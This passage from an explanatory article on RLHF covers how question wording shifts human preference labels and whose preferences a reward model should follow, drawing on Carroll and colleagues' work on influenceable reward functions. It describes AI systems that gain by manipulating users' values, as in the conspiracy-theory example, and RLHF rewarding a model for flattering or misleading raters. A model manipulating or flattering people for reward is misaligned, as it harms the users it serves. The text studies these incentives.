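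The researchers tried to move the answers towards one of the two rules that Knox and colleagues had compared. One rule scores a clip by its total points, and the other by the quality of its decisions. The table shows where the answers fitted the intended rule significantly better than a control group's answers did.

| What the researchers changed | People per condition | Points within the clip | Quality of decisions |
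|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score under the rule | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to apply the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes | No |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards the first rule. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to move answers towards a third rule, based on expected outcomes, instead moved them significantly towards the second.

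Most of these groups were small, and the tests compared individual answers instead of people, so they may overstate how certain the effects are. Still, if a company rewords its question between two rounds of data collection, a reward model could wrongly fit the effect of the rewording as a new mode. Designers can reduce this risk by recording the wording and training with each answer. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that the field still has no tools for judging whether a given answer reflects a stable preference, a weak or contextual one, or none.

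### Whose verdict should count

Even if researchers confirmed that being cut off changes what a passenger wants, designers would still have to decide which preference the car should follow. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) leaves open the similar question of whether a reward model for a group should represent the average person, a subgroup, each individual or some robust compromise.

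The calm and provoked passengers conflict only when they disagree about the same situation. If the calm passenger already agrees that the car should drive assertively after a cut-off, there is no conflict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that adding the person's state of mind to the description of the situation doesn't resolve this conflict. A reward function that includes the current mood just follows the preferences the person has in that mood.

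A system that adds up people's verdicts at each moment can have a reason to change what they value. In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He initially values this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he values each further exposure at 100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system gains by converting him. A car whose passengers give higher ratings when irritated could likewise gain by letting other drivers cut in.

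Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose verdict should count.

| Verdict that counts | Argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| The person at the start | Later changes of mind earn the system nothing | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
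| The person as they would have developed without the system | Allows for natural change | Gives up on helping people improve further |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Rules out manipulation | May leave the system little to do |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | The system cannot plan to change anyone | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Works well if the choice is right | Someone has to make that choice |
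| Every version of the person | No version is worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

They compare common forms of RLHF to the second answer, because people judge a response after reading it. Training on those judgments could reward a language model for flattering or misleading its raters.

Anger can distort judgement, which is a reason to favour the calm passenger's preferences. But a timid driver who narrowly avoids a crash may learn something that the calm version didn't know. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story behind the same numbers can make an objectionable influence seem welcome, so the mathematics alone cannot identify the right version of the person. Even following the initial preferences does not always protect them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet, but would hate being one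 once he succeeded.

The last answer in the table doesn't require choosing between the versions. Suppose that without the system, the car would stay behind the one that cut in.

| Manoeuvre | Value to the calm passenger | Value to the provoked passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 |
| Overtake smoothly | 1 | 2 |
| Force a way past | −3 | 4 |

If only the provoked passenger's preferences count, the car forces its way past. If neither the calm nor the provoked version of the passenger may end up worse off than without the system, the car overtakes smoothly. But if the calm passenger valued smooth overtaking at −1, that rule would force the car to stay behind. Designers would also have to decide what "without the system" means for a passenger who might otherwise have been driving.

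Passengers may also have views about which of their moods should decide. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent such views directly, though they suggest extending it. If a passenger says, both when calm and when angry, that the car should ignore angry requests, designers have a good reason to comply. But a person's views about this may also conflict. In another example from the paper, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.
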